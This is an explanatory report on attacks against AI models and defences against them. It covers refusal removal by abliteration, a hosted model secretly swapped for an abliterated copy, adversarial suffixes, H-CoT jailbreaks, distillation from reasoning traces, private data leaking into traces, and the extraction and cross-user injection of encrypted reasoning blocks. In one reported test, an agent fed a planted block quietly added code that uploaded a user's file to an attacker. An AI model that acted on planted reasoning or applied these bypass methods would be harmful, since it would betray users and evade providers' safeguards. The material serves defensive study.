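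Removing refusals may do more damage to reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed the refusal direction from four of them, and their scores generally fell on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The paper measured this direction while the models were reasoning, and it differed considerably from the direction measured at the end of the user's request. Refusal in these models therefore probably depends on more than one place in the text. Removing it at both places takes a larger edit, which is more likely to disturb the reasoning.

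Abliteration can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) had models from two families make thousands of harmless decisions, none of which the original models had refused. The abliterated copies were more optimistic, justified themselves at greater length and used fewer hedging words. Confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. Someone who relies on such a model for advice may get worse judgement, which ordinary tests of knowledge wouldn't detect.

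Removing a model's refusals through abliteration doesn't add skill. Young cites a test in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. An abliterated model is about as dangerous as its abilities allow, so abliteration matters more as open-weight models improve.

### The model swap at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect rents out access to open-weight models. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an unauthorised party replaced one of the company's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash deployments with an abliterated copy at 01:24 UTC on 8 November. The copy answered customers' requests for a little over 53 hours, until 06:35 on 10 November.

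The intruder didn't need to edit the model, because the abliterated weights were already public. The intruder also left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration unchanged. Comparing the host's template with DeepSeek's original would catch the template attacks that Fogel and colleagues built, but here it would have shown no difference.

In the company's later tests, the substitute did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, a test of how well agents use tools and follow a set of rules. But the original refused 600 of 653 harmful requests across three other benchmarks, while the substitute refused only 3. Of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, the original refused 98 and the substitute 1. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, of which they refused 304 and 2, and the substitute answered all 240 HarmBench requests, 198 of which the original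 had refused. These are the company's own figures, but they are consistent with Young's measurements of other public copies.

The swap became public through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hosts such as Prime Intellect. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that OpenRouter emailed affected customers and that one of them, a developer, posted the email, which said that an attacker "with administrative access" had made the swap. Traffic began to return to the original model at 05:38 on 10 November. Prime Intellect took the whole cluster out of service three days later and published its notice on 19 November.

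Prime Intellect says it examined the disks and memory of every machine involved and recovered every version of the software the intruder had used to redirect requests. It found no evidence that anyone had recorded customers' requests or the model's answers, or had reached other models, machines or customer credentials. It contacted the affected customers and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from that period.

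The company hasn't said how the intruder got in or how many requests the copy answered, and the motive is unknown. Its service keeps no record of requests, which protects customers' privacy but makes it harder to work out who received an answer that the original would have refused.

A customer could have noticed the swap by sending a few requests that the model should refuse. The original model answered only 2% of the JailbreakBench requests. If each answer were independent, it would answer three in a row with probability 0.02³, or eight in a million, while the copy would do so about 97% of the time. But most customers test whether a service gives good answers, and this service did.

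An intruder with the same access to a closed model's servers would have had no ready-made abliterated copy to install. They would have had to edit the weights on the provider's machines, which takes longer and gives the provider more chances to notice.

### Using open weights to attack closed models

The weights also let an attacker search for a string of tokens, usually called an adversarial suffix, that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Software uses the weights to estimate how replacing each token would change the probability that the model begins by agreeing. It makes a promising replacement, recalculates and repeats this hundreds of times. The resulting suffix often looks like gibberish. Finding one takes more computing than writing a persuasive prompt, but the search is automatic.

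Someone who already has the weights gains little from searching for adversarial suffixes, since abliteration removes refusals for all requests at once. Suffixes matter much more if they also work on closed models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on small open models and successfully used some of them against commercial chatbots.

More recent results suggest this has become much harder. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the search, ran it for 500 steps on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and tried the resulting suffix on closed models. It succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so the two models may share weaknesses. On GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, the success rate was higher than for earlier methods but still low. These targets are old, so the result is not direct evidence about the closed models of late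 2026.

Small differences between models can be enough to stop an attack suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes that worked well on an open model on copies of that model given light extra training with LoRA. The success rate dropped to zero every time. A closed model from another company differs from the attacker's model far more than those copies differed from the original.

Some suffixes do transfer, however. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor of transfer was how far a suffix pushed the model's internal activity away from the refusal direction. So for a single request, these suffixes do roughly what abliteration does permanently. The researchers used their findings to build stronger attacks, so the low success rates of today's suffixes may not last.

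For now, published weights help an attacker most against other copies of the same model. Zhu and colleagues found stand-ins for special tokens, and these work on any host that serves the same weights. The evidence that open weights endanger unrelated closed models is much weaker, and attackers of closed models have easier methods, such as inventing an earlier reply from the assistant.

### Training a model to resist tampering

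No developer can stop people from changing weights they have downloaded, but several research groups have tried to make the changes less useful. In one approach, called TAR, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful material during training, as an attacker would, measures how well that worked, and adjusts the weights so that it works less well next time. Another approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous subject matter disrupts its internal activity but ordinary text does not.

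O'Brien and colleagues reviewed tests of these methods and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. They left TAR out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate, and other researchers had found it damaged the model's fluency and general abilities.

TAR and a similar method called SEAM also assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that nobody had tested them against abliteration or prefilling, which need no training. Young surveyed such tests and found poor results. An attacker who tried 96 small edits to Llama-3.1-8B and kept the best one succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models with fine-tuning defences, compared with 99% against a model with none.

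Young lists several other defences, aimed at abliteration itself, that had better results. Training Llama-3-8B while repeatedly removing its refusal direction cut that attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. Teaching models to give longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more of the text, so abliteration lowered the refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. A third defence, which adds decoy directions to mislead software searching for the real one, cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

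Most of these defences make the refusal direction harder to find or remove. They may help much less against methods that don't involve finding a direction, such as the one that worked so well on Gemma. Young also describes a defence meant to take effect after an attacker removes the refusals, in which developers train the model to give false answers to dangerous questions. This could waste an attacker's time, but an expert would recognise the errors, and a developer would have to be sure that honest users never received the false answers.

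Research groups have tested defences against different attacks and measured success differently, so it is hard to say which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of attack. Even a small change in an attack's settings can reverse a result.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

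The defences above are meant to protect a model that already contains dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep such knowledge out of a model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, first removing material related to biological weapons for some models but not others.

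The filter searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged the roughly 8% that contained two or more. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

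The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions stand in for knowledge that might be dangerous, but are not dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

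The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. They used more steps and more distinct examples than any of the ten earlier studies they compared their work with. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training.

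A second experiment, in which the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, helps to explain the difference. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the model's hidden knowledge of biological threats came back. The filtered models gained no such knowledge, because the articles contained none.

Safety training appears to change a model's behaviour only shallowly, leaving the underlying abilities in the weights. An attacker only has to disrupt that behaviour, and almost any further training will do so. If the knowledge was never in the weights, the attacker has to train the model on text that contains it. Finding that text takes some expertise, and the attacker must then pay for enough training for the model to learn it. Abliteration doesn't help in this case, because it removes refusals without adding knowledge.

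The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end NVIDIA processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour each. So the experiment shows that filtering can defeat an attacker with a small budget, but not whether it would stop a government or a well-funded group. The models were also small, hadn't been trained as chatbots and had no reasoning stage. A much stronger reasoning model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it did learn.

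Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge about particular pathogens sits in a small share of documents, which a developer can remove without making the model worse for most users. Hacking draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for, so a developer could hardly filter it out. Some developers say they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

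The team also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to make the models even harder to retrain. It gave no clear benefit, and sometimes the models' scores on the dangerous subjects rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use facts it reads in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and use facts that had been kept out of their training. This weakness matters more for current reasoning models than for the small models in the experiment, because many reasoning models run as agents that search the web and read what they find.

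Circuit breaking stopped models from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt, because it disrupts the model's handling of the whole subject, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But an attacker can fine-tune the model to undo the circuit breaking and then supply the missing facts in the prompt, and no tested defence withstood the two attacks together.

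That attacker already has the documents, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could read them without the model's help. Filtering therefore still keeps information from a novice who doesn't know what to look for. It protects less against someone who has collected the right papers but can't follow them, because a filtered model can still explain a difficult text.

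## What readable reasoning gives away

Visible reasoning gives readers only text, without the control over the model that comes with holding its weights. But a competitor can train another model on that text, and an attacker can use it to work out why a request failed. The text may also contain dangerous details or personal data. Providers that return summaries hope to avoid these problems while still letting customers follow the model's work. How well this works depends on how much of the reasoning the summary retains.

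### Why a worked solution teaches more than an answer

Suppose a developer wants a student model to learn to multiply 17 by 24. If the training example contains only the question and the answer, 408, the student has to do the whole multiplication before it writes anything. If the example includes the working, the student learns to write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. Each step is easy once the earlier ones are written down. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time reaches the right answer about 86% of the time (0.95³). It can also use the same steps on other multiplications.

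In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) measured the difference. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, on questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. They instructed two other models to shorten the traces but keep the essential steps. They then trained student models on the full traces, the shortened traces or the answers alone. The table shows the accuracy of three students of the Qwen teacher, all trained with LoRA.

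| Student | Full traces | Traces cut to about 14% of their length | Traces cut to about 9% | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |

Every student did best when trained on full traces and worst when trained on answers alone. The milder shortening kept 45% to 84% of the improvement that full traces gave over answers. When the researchers instead cut the traces off partway, the two smaller students in the table did much worse than with rewritten traces of the same length. The students apparently benefited from seeing a complete argument, even a brief one. A provider's summaries may teach less than these did, since the provider isn't trying to preserve every useful step.

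### How much a summary holds back

OpenAI published its own comparison in November 2026, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the figures in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and another on the complete traces. It then gave both a little reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software.

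| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning allowance | Student of summaries | Student of full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest (about 520,000 tokens) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
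| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest (about 520,000 tokens) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With the largest allowance, the student model trained on full traces did better on both tests. OpenAI concluded that training on full traces, even from permitted work, can give a model skills that go beyond that work. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since a reasoning trace from repairing software may help train a model to attack it.

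But the student trained on summaries also learned a lot. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised its score from 1.5% to 30.6% and narrowed its gap to the student trained on full traces from 11.8 percentage points to 7.8. On ExploitBench, the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8. With the small token budget, the student trained on summaries scored higher. One possible reason is that students trained on long traces also write long traces and run out of tokens. In experiments by Griot and colleagues, students trained on full traces wrote 3 to 19 times as much as those trained on shortened ones.

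Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries could be as useful as full traces for training other models. They had a weak model expand each summary and answer into an approximate trace, trained small student models on the results, and then applied reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded summaries did worse than those trained on full traces. Afterwards, there was essentially no gap on the harder mathematics problems. Results were similar for summaries from two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces the researchers had recovered for comparison.

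Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the student did on its successful attempts, so it teaches little about a problem the student never solves. If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A student that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. If training on an approximate trace raises the success rate per attempt to 5%, the student has a 96% chance of producing at least one success for reinforcement learning to build on. The approximate trace can therefore be much worse than the original and still get the student started.

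Neither experiment settles how well summaries protect a frontier model. Javaheri and colleagues used student models with at most 3 billion parameters and tested only mathematics. OpenAI used tasks closer to what real copyists want, but it trained the student on unexpanded summaries, and a determined copyist would expand them first. *TraceForge* (2026) describes an earlier method of inventing reasoning from a question, its answer and sometimes a summary. Training on the invented reasoning could beat training on answers alone, and in some settings training on the original traces, but it gave weaker results on coding. Summaries may therefore protect long programming tasks better than mathematics.

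Honest developers also use traces to train models. DeepSeek trained smaller reasoning models on curated reasoning from R1, and a company with permission to use an open model's traces can train a cheap specialist model in the same way. Customers of a closed model usually have no such permission, so hiding its traces takes away little that they could have used for training.

### The distillation campaigns of early 2026

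In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described outsiders copying their models on a large scale. In a memo to American lawmakers, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on the abilities of models from OpenAI and other leading laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

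Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. The prompts focused on programming, tool use and the reasoning that agents need. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to spot.

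*China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, put the dataset of worked examples used to train DeepSeek-R1 at only 6.4 billion tokens. The think tank says that the copied text would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude" even after dividing it among the three companies. An equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much, which is somewhat less than "orders of magnitude" suggests. The shares were also far from equal, since DeepSeek and Moonshot together made only about 3 million of the exchanges.

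No one knows how much all this improved the Chinese models. A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which the think tank expects would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if someone had the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which could be because their developers copied those skills or because they put most of their own effort there. The think tank argues that capable companies wouldn't spend so much on distillation unless it worked, which is plausible but doesn't show how well it worked. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that a developer may use another company's model at several stages of a long process, which makes that model's exact contribution hard to determine.

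Outsiders also have to take much of the attribution on trust. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that OpenAI published no technical evidence when it blamed people working for Moonshot for part of a later campaign.

Hiding the reasoning trace would block only some of this copying. The think tank describes four uses for a stronger model's output, and only one requires the trace. For the other three, a copyist trains on the model's finished answers, has it clean up training data, or has it grade a student model's attempts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, copyists also ask models to criticise a piece of reasoning or explain a grade in detail, which puts useful reasoning in the answer itself.

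### Dangerous detail behind a refusal

While deciding whether to help with a dangerous request, a model may write information about the subject in its trace and then refuse in its answer.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other 2025 papers, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Zhou and colleagues, found that the reasoning traces of open models such as DeepSeek-R1 often included harmful content even when the final answers were safe. Struppek and colleagues found the same pattern in newer Chinese models using prefill tests, in which the researchers wrote the start of the output themselves.

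Attack success rates that count dangerous reasoning traces overstate what a customer would get from a service that hides its reasoning. For a service such as DeepSeek's, which shows both the reasoning and the answer, rates based on answers alone understate it.

Showing a summary instead of the full reasoning should do more to keep dangerous information from users than it does to prevent distillation. A novice who wants a dangerous recipe can't easily supply missing quantities, whereas someone distilling the model can fill in a missing step of algebra. The model that writes the summary can leave out dangerous details, and the provider can run a guardrail on the result. Few honest customers would miss these details, but safety researchers might. When a model refuses a request but its trace is full of dangerous information, the trace is evidence that the model has the knowledge and that someone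 who gets past the refusal could obtain it.

### Personal data in the trace

A personal assistant needs access to information about its user that it shouldn't share with everyone. It might reasonably give a doctor the user's age and medical history, but a restaurant taking a booking needs neither. Green and colleagues tested whether models leave out details the recipient doesn't need, in their reasoning as well as in their answers.

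The researchers tested 13 openly available models, from 8 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including ordinary language models and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For the main test, they invented 20 people with 26 pieces of personal information each. They asked the model whether to share each piece in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, which made 4,160 questions in all. They also ran the models as agents on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites. An automated detector checked the reasoning traces and answers for private data.

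The researchers told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real information, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 5% of its traces and the other reasoning models in roughly 1% or less. Private data appeared in about half of the traces from most models, with a range from 19% to 78%. In a hand-checked sample of traces with leaks, about three quarters repeated one item that the question had asked about. When asked about someone's age, for example, the model wrote down the age before deciding whether to reveal it.

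When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that kept private data private rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. The models seemed to become more cautious by going over the data again, which gave them more chances to write it into the trace. They also shared information slightly less often when the situation called for it.

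Private details in the trace, such as the user's age, matter mainly when someone other than the user can read them. Reasoning sometimes leaked by accident, with the models putting it into their answers 5.55% of the time on average. An attacker could also plant a simple instruction that made the models repeat their reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the application's instructions had missed.

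Automatically replacing the data in the trace with placeholders before the model answered improved the privacy of the answers by about 3 percentage points on average, but made the models about 8 points worse at sharing what they should. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, as its answers became more useful and no less private. Still, developers generally can't assume that a model will reason equally well about a person when it can't see their details.

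The study covers only open models from 2025 or earlier, and most of its results come from single questions rather than agent tasks. The risk is probably larger for current agents, which read more private material and write longer traces. Panfilov and colleagues warned in 2026 that anyone who could recover hidden reasoning from agents' logs could extract passwords and personal data on a large scale.

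Javaheri and colleagues also suggest that summaries keep models from leaking memorised passwords and access keys. A useful summary can mention that the agent logged in but omit the password, or mention that the agent decided not to share the user's age but omit the age.

### Clues for an attacker

An attacker who can read the reasoning trace behind a refusal can learn which phrase the model flagged, which rule it treated as relevant and how close it came to complying. The attacker can then change the part of the request that led to the refusal. With only the refusal, they would know that the request failed but would have to guess what to change.

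Martin Kuo and colleagues demonstrated a more direct use in the February 2025 paper *H-CoT*. They attacked reasoning models that considered safety before answering and displayed some of their reasoning, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Imitating the displayed reasoning in a request could make a model behave as if it had already finished its safety check. On their test set, o1 went from refusing nearly every harmful request to refusing almost none, even though OpenAI showed users only a summary of its reasoning.

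These results no longer describe today's closed models. The companies that make them have since changed the models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI now return a summary of the reasoning only when a developer requests one. Open-weight models remain easier to imitate. The imitation safety assessments that Struppek and colleagues wrote for gpt-oss-120b also relied on knowing what the model's safety reasoning looks like, but they had to be placed in the model's own output, which *H-CoT* did not require.

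A provider could leave the safety reasoning out of its summaries. That would deny attackers most of these clues, but honest customers whose requests were wrongly refused would no longer know what to rephrase. It would also only slow down an attacker who can send enough requests. Javaheri and colleagues mention Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that finds ways past a closed model's safeguards by querying it many times.

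### What readers can catch

The clearest evidence that traces help defenders comes from the tampered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues built. Every time the attack succeeded, the hidden instruction was mentioned in Qwen's trace. A customer who had only a summary would have seen that mention only if the summarising model included it.

Traces also show why a model made a mistake. Green and colleagues read 100 cases in which a model had put private data in its answer. In about 40% of them, the model had misinterpreted what the situation called for. In another 11%, it had treated a request for the data as permission to share it. A developer might fix the first problem with clearer instructions about the task and the second by training the model not to treat a request as permission, but the leaked answers alone would look much the same. The researchers left closed models out of the study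 partly because many of them don't show their raw reasoning.

Timing also matters for people who, like O'Shei, want traces so they can supervise agents. A summary could be enough if it arrived before a destructive action and mentioned the warning sign. For an agent that edits files or spends money, a full trace is safer because the customer can search it for any mention of the file or payment. Neither gives any warning if the model never writes down what it is about to do.

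A provider might be able to show reasoning to customers who supervise agents and hide it from copyists, because the customers need traces of their own tasks, while copyists want traces of a huge variety of tasks. Javaheri and colleagues think copying is easier to recognise in a set of related requests than in a single one. But the provider has to connect the requests first, and copyists spread theirs across thousands of accounts.

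## Can a provider keep reasoning hidden, and at what cost?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't let customers read their models' raw reasoning, but a response can include an encrypted copy of it, which the customer stores and returns with the next request. In 2026, academic researchers and people copying models on a large scale both found ways to turn these encrypted copies back into plain text. The companies have since made this much harder, but some of their fixes also inconvenience honest developers, and customers still can't tell what is in the encrypted copies they store.

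### Why customers store text they can't read

An agent that pauses to use a tool needs its earlier reasoning back when it resumes. The provider could keep that reasoning on its own servers, but Panfilov and colleagues explain that providers avoid the expense by having the customer hold the reasoning and send it back. This also suits customers who have asked the provider to retain none of their data, one of several cases the cryptographer Matthew Green lists in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026).

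Encryption stops the customer from reading the reasoning block, and a built-in check stops them from changing it. The check also matters for safety, because a customer who could edit a returned block could try to make a closed model help with harmful requests. Struppek and colleagues got gpt-oss-120b to help with such requests by writing the start of its reasoning, including the conclusion that the request was safe.

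The blocks appear to use a standard method called authenticated encryption. The provider takes the reasoning r, a secret key K and some information d about where the reasoning belongs, and computes an unreadable text c and a short check value t:

(c, t) = Enc(K, r, d).

The provider needs K to recover r later, and recovery fails if c, t or d has changed. The information in d doesn't have to be secret. If it includes the customer's account, the model's name and a fingerprint of the conversation so far, a block from Ana's conversation with a strong model won't open in Ben's conversation with a weak one, because d is different. If d leaves those details out, the block opens in both conversations.

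In the first half of 2026, the providers' blocks were closer to the second case. They could be reused across conversations and users, and many could be reused across models. No provider had described its scheme in detail, but Panfilov and colleagues concluded from the blocks' behaviour that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. An attacker didn't need to break the encryption, because the provider's own servers would decrypt a valid block for anyone who sent it.

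### The warning in May

Matthew Green came across the blocks by accident in May 2026, when an agent he was setting up produced an error message about a signature in Claude's "thinking" block. He spent a weekend testing what Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs would accept. Changing any of the encrypted text caused an error, but both services accepted an unmodified block in a different conversation or a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from other OpenAI models, while Claude models accepted each other's blocks less consistently.

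A service could accept a block without the model using it, so he looked for signs that the models were reading what he sent. He usually found none. But in one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number, and the number then appeared in a new session on another account that had received only the block. He had less success getting models to repeat something they had been told not to reveal, because they mostly followed that instruction even after he moved the block.

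He also found a leak that better encryption would not fix. A customer can see the size of a block and the number of reasoning tokens the model used, and anyone chatting with the model can time its replies. If the model reasons longer for one value of a secret than for another, these measurements reveal the secret. He demonstrated this by recovering an eight-bit secret from an application's instructions, using ten trials per bit. At that rate, recovering an eight-character password (64 bits) would take 640 requests. An attacker could not feasibly recover thousands of words of reasoning this way, so the leak threatens short secrets but is of little use for distillation.

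Matthew Green reported both findings. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and he sent his test programs too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was mostly fine, since he had shown that blocks could be moved but not that anyone could reliably read them. Still, he advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts before someone found a serious use for them.

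### Recovering the reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues found a way to extract hidden reasoning in tests in early July, which they published in August. Companies train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, and may add filters that look for it in the output, but their cheaper models often have weaker protection. The researchers bypassed a strong model's refusal training by giving its reasoning block to a weaker model from the same company, which could read the reasoning and was more easily prompted to copy it out.

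The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not equally well. Every Gemini model tested could read every other Gemini model's blocks. Claude models could also read each other's, except that only Claude Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks. OpenAI's older models could not read blocks from the GPT-5.6 family, so the researchers had to use a GPT-5.6 model, whose safeguards against distillation took much more effort to get past.

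A model asked for hidden text might make it up. Matthew Green had tried to extract the confidential system prompts of GPT and Claude models. He concluded that they had none when used through the API, but both readily invented plausible ones. Panfilov and colleagues therefore needed a way to check their results without having the original reasoning.

Researchers used API billing data to test whether they had recovered a model's full reasoning or only a summary. An API reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, because customers pay for them. The researchers had models solve 120 competitive programming problems, recovered the reasoning for each, and counted its tokens using the model that had produced it. For most problems, the count was close to the billed number. A 600-token summary of 4,000 tokens of reasoning, for example, would have failed this test.

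Matching the hidden reasoning in length doesn't prove that the recovered text has the same content, and the researchers acknowledge they could not verify every token. But the recovered text was more detailed than the official summaries, and some of it contained access keys and personal details that weren't in the visible input. A model inventing a plausible trace would have had no source for those. There is good evidence that most of the text was real, although individual words may be wrong.

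Extraction was also cheap. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 traces, each with 12,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, would cost about $720. This excludes the cost of generating the reasoning, but a copyist could avoid some of that by collecting blocks other people had published. The provider would then see no suspicious requests to its strongest model, only requests to the cheap model that did the copying.

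### What was in other people's logs

Developers often publish complete records of their agents' sessions so that others can check or reproduce the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these records from GitHub and Hugging Face, involving Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They used an AI model to search the recovered text for private information, and deleted the secrets after counting them.

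Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but a session had 47 blocks on average, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one real item. Many of the names and addresses came from benchmarks that give the agent an invented person to work for. Sessions from real users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses, as well as other private details.

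Of the 704 private items recovered from the encrypted reasoning in genuine users' conversations, 640 also appeared in the visible text, where anyone could have read them without decrypting anything. The other 64 appeared only in the reasoning. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have been in the visible text until the user removed them before publishing.

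Users could make the problem worse by asking an agent to remove private details from a session, because the model rereads the conversation and may list in its hidden reasoning exactly what it has to delete. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys it was supposed to remove before the user put a project online. The user could clean the visible files and still publish the keys inside a block of hidden reasoning.

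The researchers expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, because agents working privately are more likely to handle sensitive information. They did not test this. A company that keeps its agents' logs for years could be storing customers' passwords without knowing it.

Because blocks could be moved between users, an attacker could also get a model to reason about a harmful instruction, then plant the resulting block in a published session. If another user continued that session, their model would receive the instruction as part of its own earlier reasoning. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the presentation-editing script the user had asked for but added code that uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly uploaded its research notes. A guardrail that checked only the visible conversation would have found no malicious text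 in it. These demonstrations didn't measure how often the attack would succeed.

The study also includes an example of dangerous detail in hidden reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.8 was asked about cars that are easy to steal, its visible answer advised manufacturers on preventing theft, while its hidden reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves use. The information was fairly mild and this is the study's only example, so it doesn't show how often closed models reason through seriously dangerous material.

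Panfilov and colleagues informed the providers before publishing. All of them acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer recover reasoning with the same attacks. But the security firm Xint found a way around OpenAI's August fix that same month, and OpenAI released a further fix on 23 October, according to Becker (2026) in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*.

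### The campaign OpenAI found in July

Others had been extracting reasoning before the August paper appeared. Johnson reports that OpenAI first noticed a small amount of suspicious activity on 1 July, about a month after Matthew Green's post. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users.

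The people behind the campaign had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and used another to recover it as plain text. OpenAI emphasises that they "did not break our encryption" or gain direct access to stored conversations. This is true but offers limited reassurance, because the encryption allowed them to recover the reasoning without doing either. OpenAI fixed the flaw, banned accounts, tightened its sign-up process and expanded monitoring of network traffic.

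The 16,000 prompts average four per user, which would hardly stand out in any one account. OpenAI could detect the campaign only by finding what thousands of accounts had in common. The published numbers count only prompts and users, so they don't show how much reasoning the operation obtained or whether anyone trained a model on it.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the campaign's activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it wasn't clear whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That may be justified, since explaining how it recognised the operators would help them avoid detection next time, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

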